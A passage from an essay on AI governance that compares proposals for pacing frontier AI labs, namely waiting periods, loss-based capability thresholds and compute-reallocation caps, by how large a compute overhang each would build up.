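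These are very uncertain median estimates from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. A lab that holds back one pretraining run likewise uses the chips for something else.

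Critics took this as proof that the plan is far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland wants labs to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. But the plan's weakness also limits overhangs, because each new model is held for a fixed time and then put to use, so nothing accumulates from one model to the next. Even a 90-day wait builds up only about 1.5 times more compute.

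The plan that Altman and Brockman proposed on the same day as Amodei's sequel could build up a much larger overhang. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on superintelligence as a way to keep people in charge. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The thresholds could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, but don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

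A lab waiting below a limit could keep buying chips and improving its methods, as in the last row of the pause table. But it couldn't release the whole overhang at once, because the next threshold would stop it. Suppose the limits were 0.05 apart in loss (an invented spacing) and a lab sat at 0.76. The 2020 scaling formula, only a rough guide here, implies that each step would take about four times the effective compute. A lab with a 27-fold reserve could get down to about 0.64, so it would have to stop and show its safeguards twice. A single ban with an end date wouldn't force these stops. The weak point of using loss as the measure is that it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning or longer answers, so a lab could use its reserve on those without coming near a limit.

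Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the inputs instead. Labs would publish how they divide their computing, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Labs would also move much of their computing from improving models to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, the share used to improve models falls from 64% to 19%. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

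This keeps every chip busy and gives chip makers no reason to slow down, but for the same reason it builds up a visible overhang. When such a cap ended, a lab could raise research from 19% back to 64% of its computing, a 3.4-fold increase, less whatever it had promised to customers. Chips bought in the meantime would add to that. Raising the cap a few points at a time would spread out the increase. Larsen and Dean want to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place, so that the cap doesn't simply expire.
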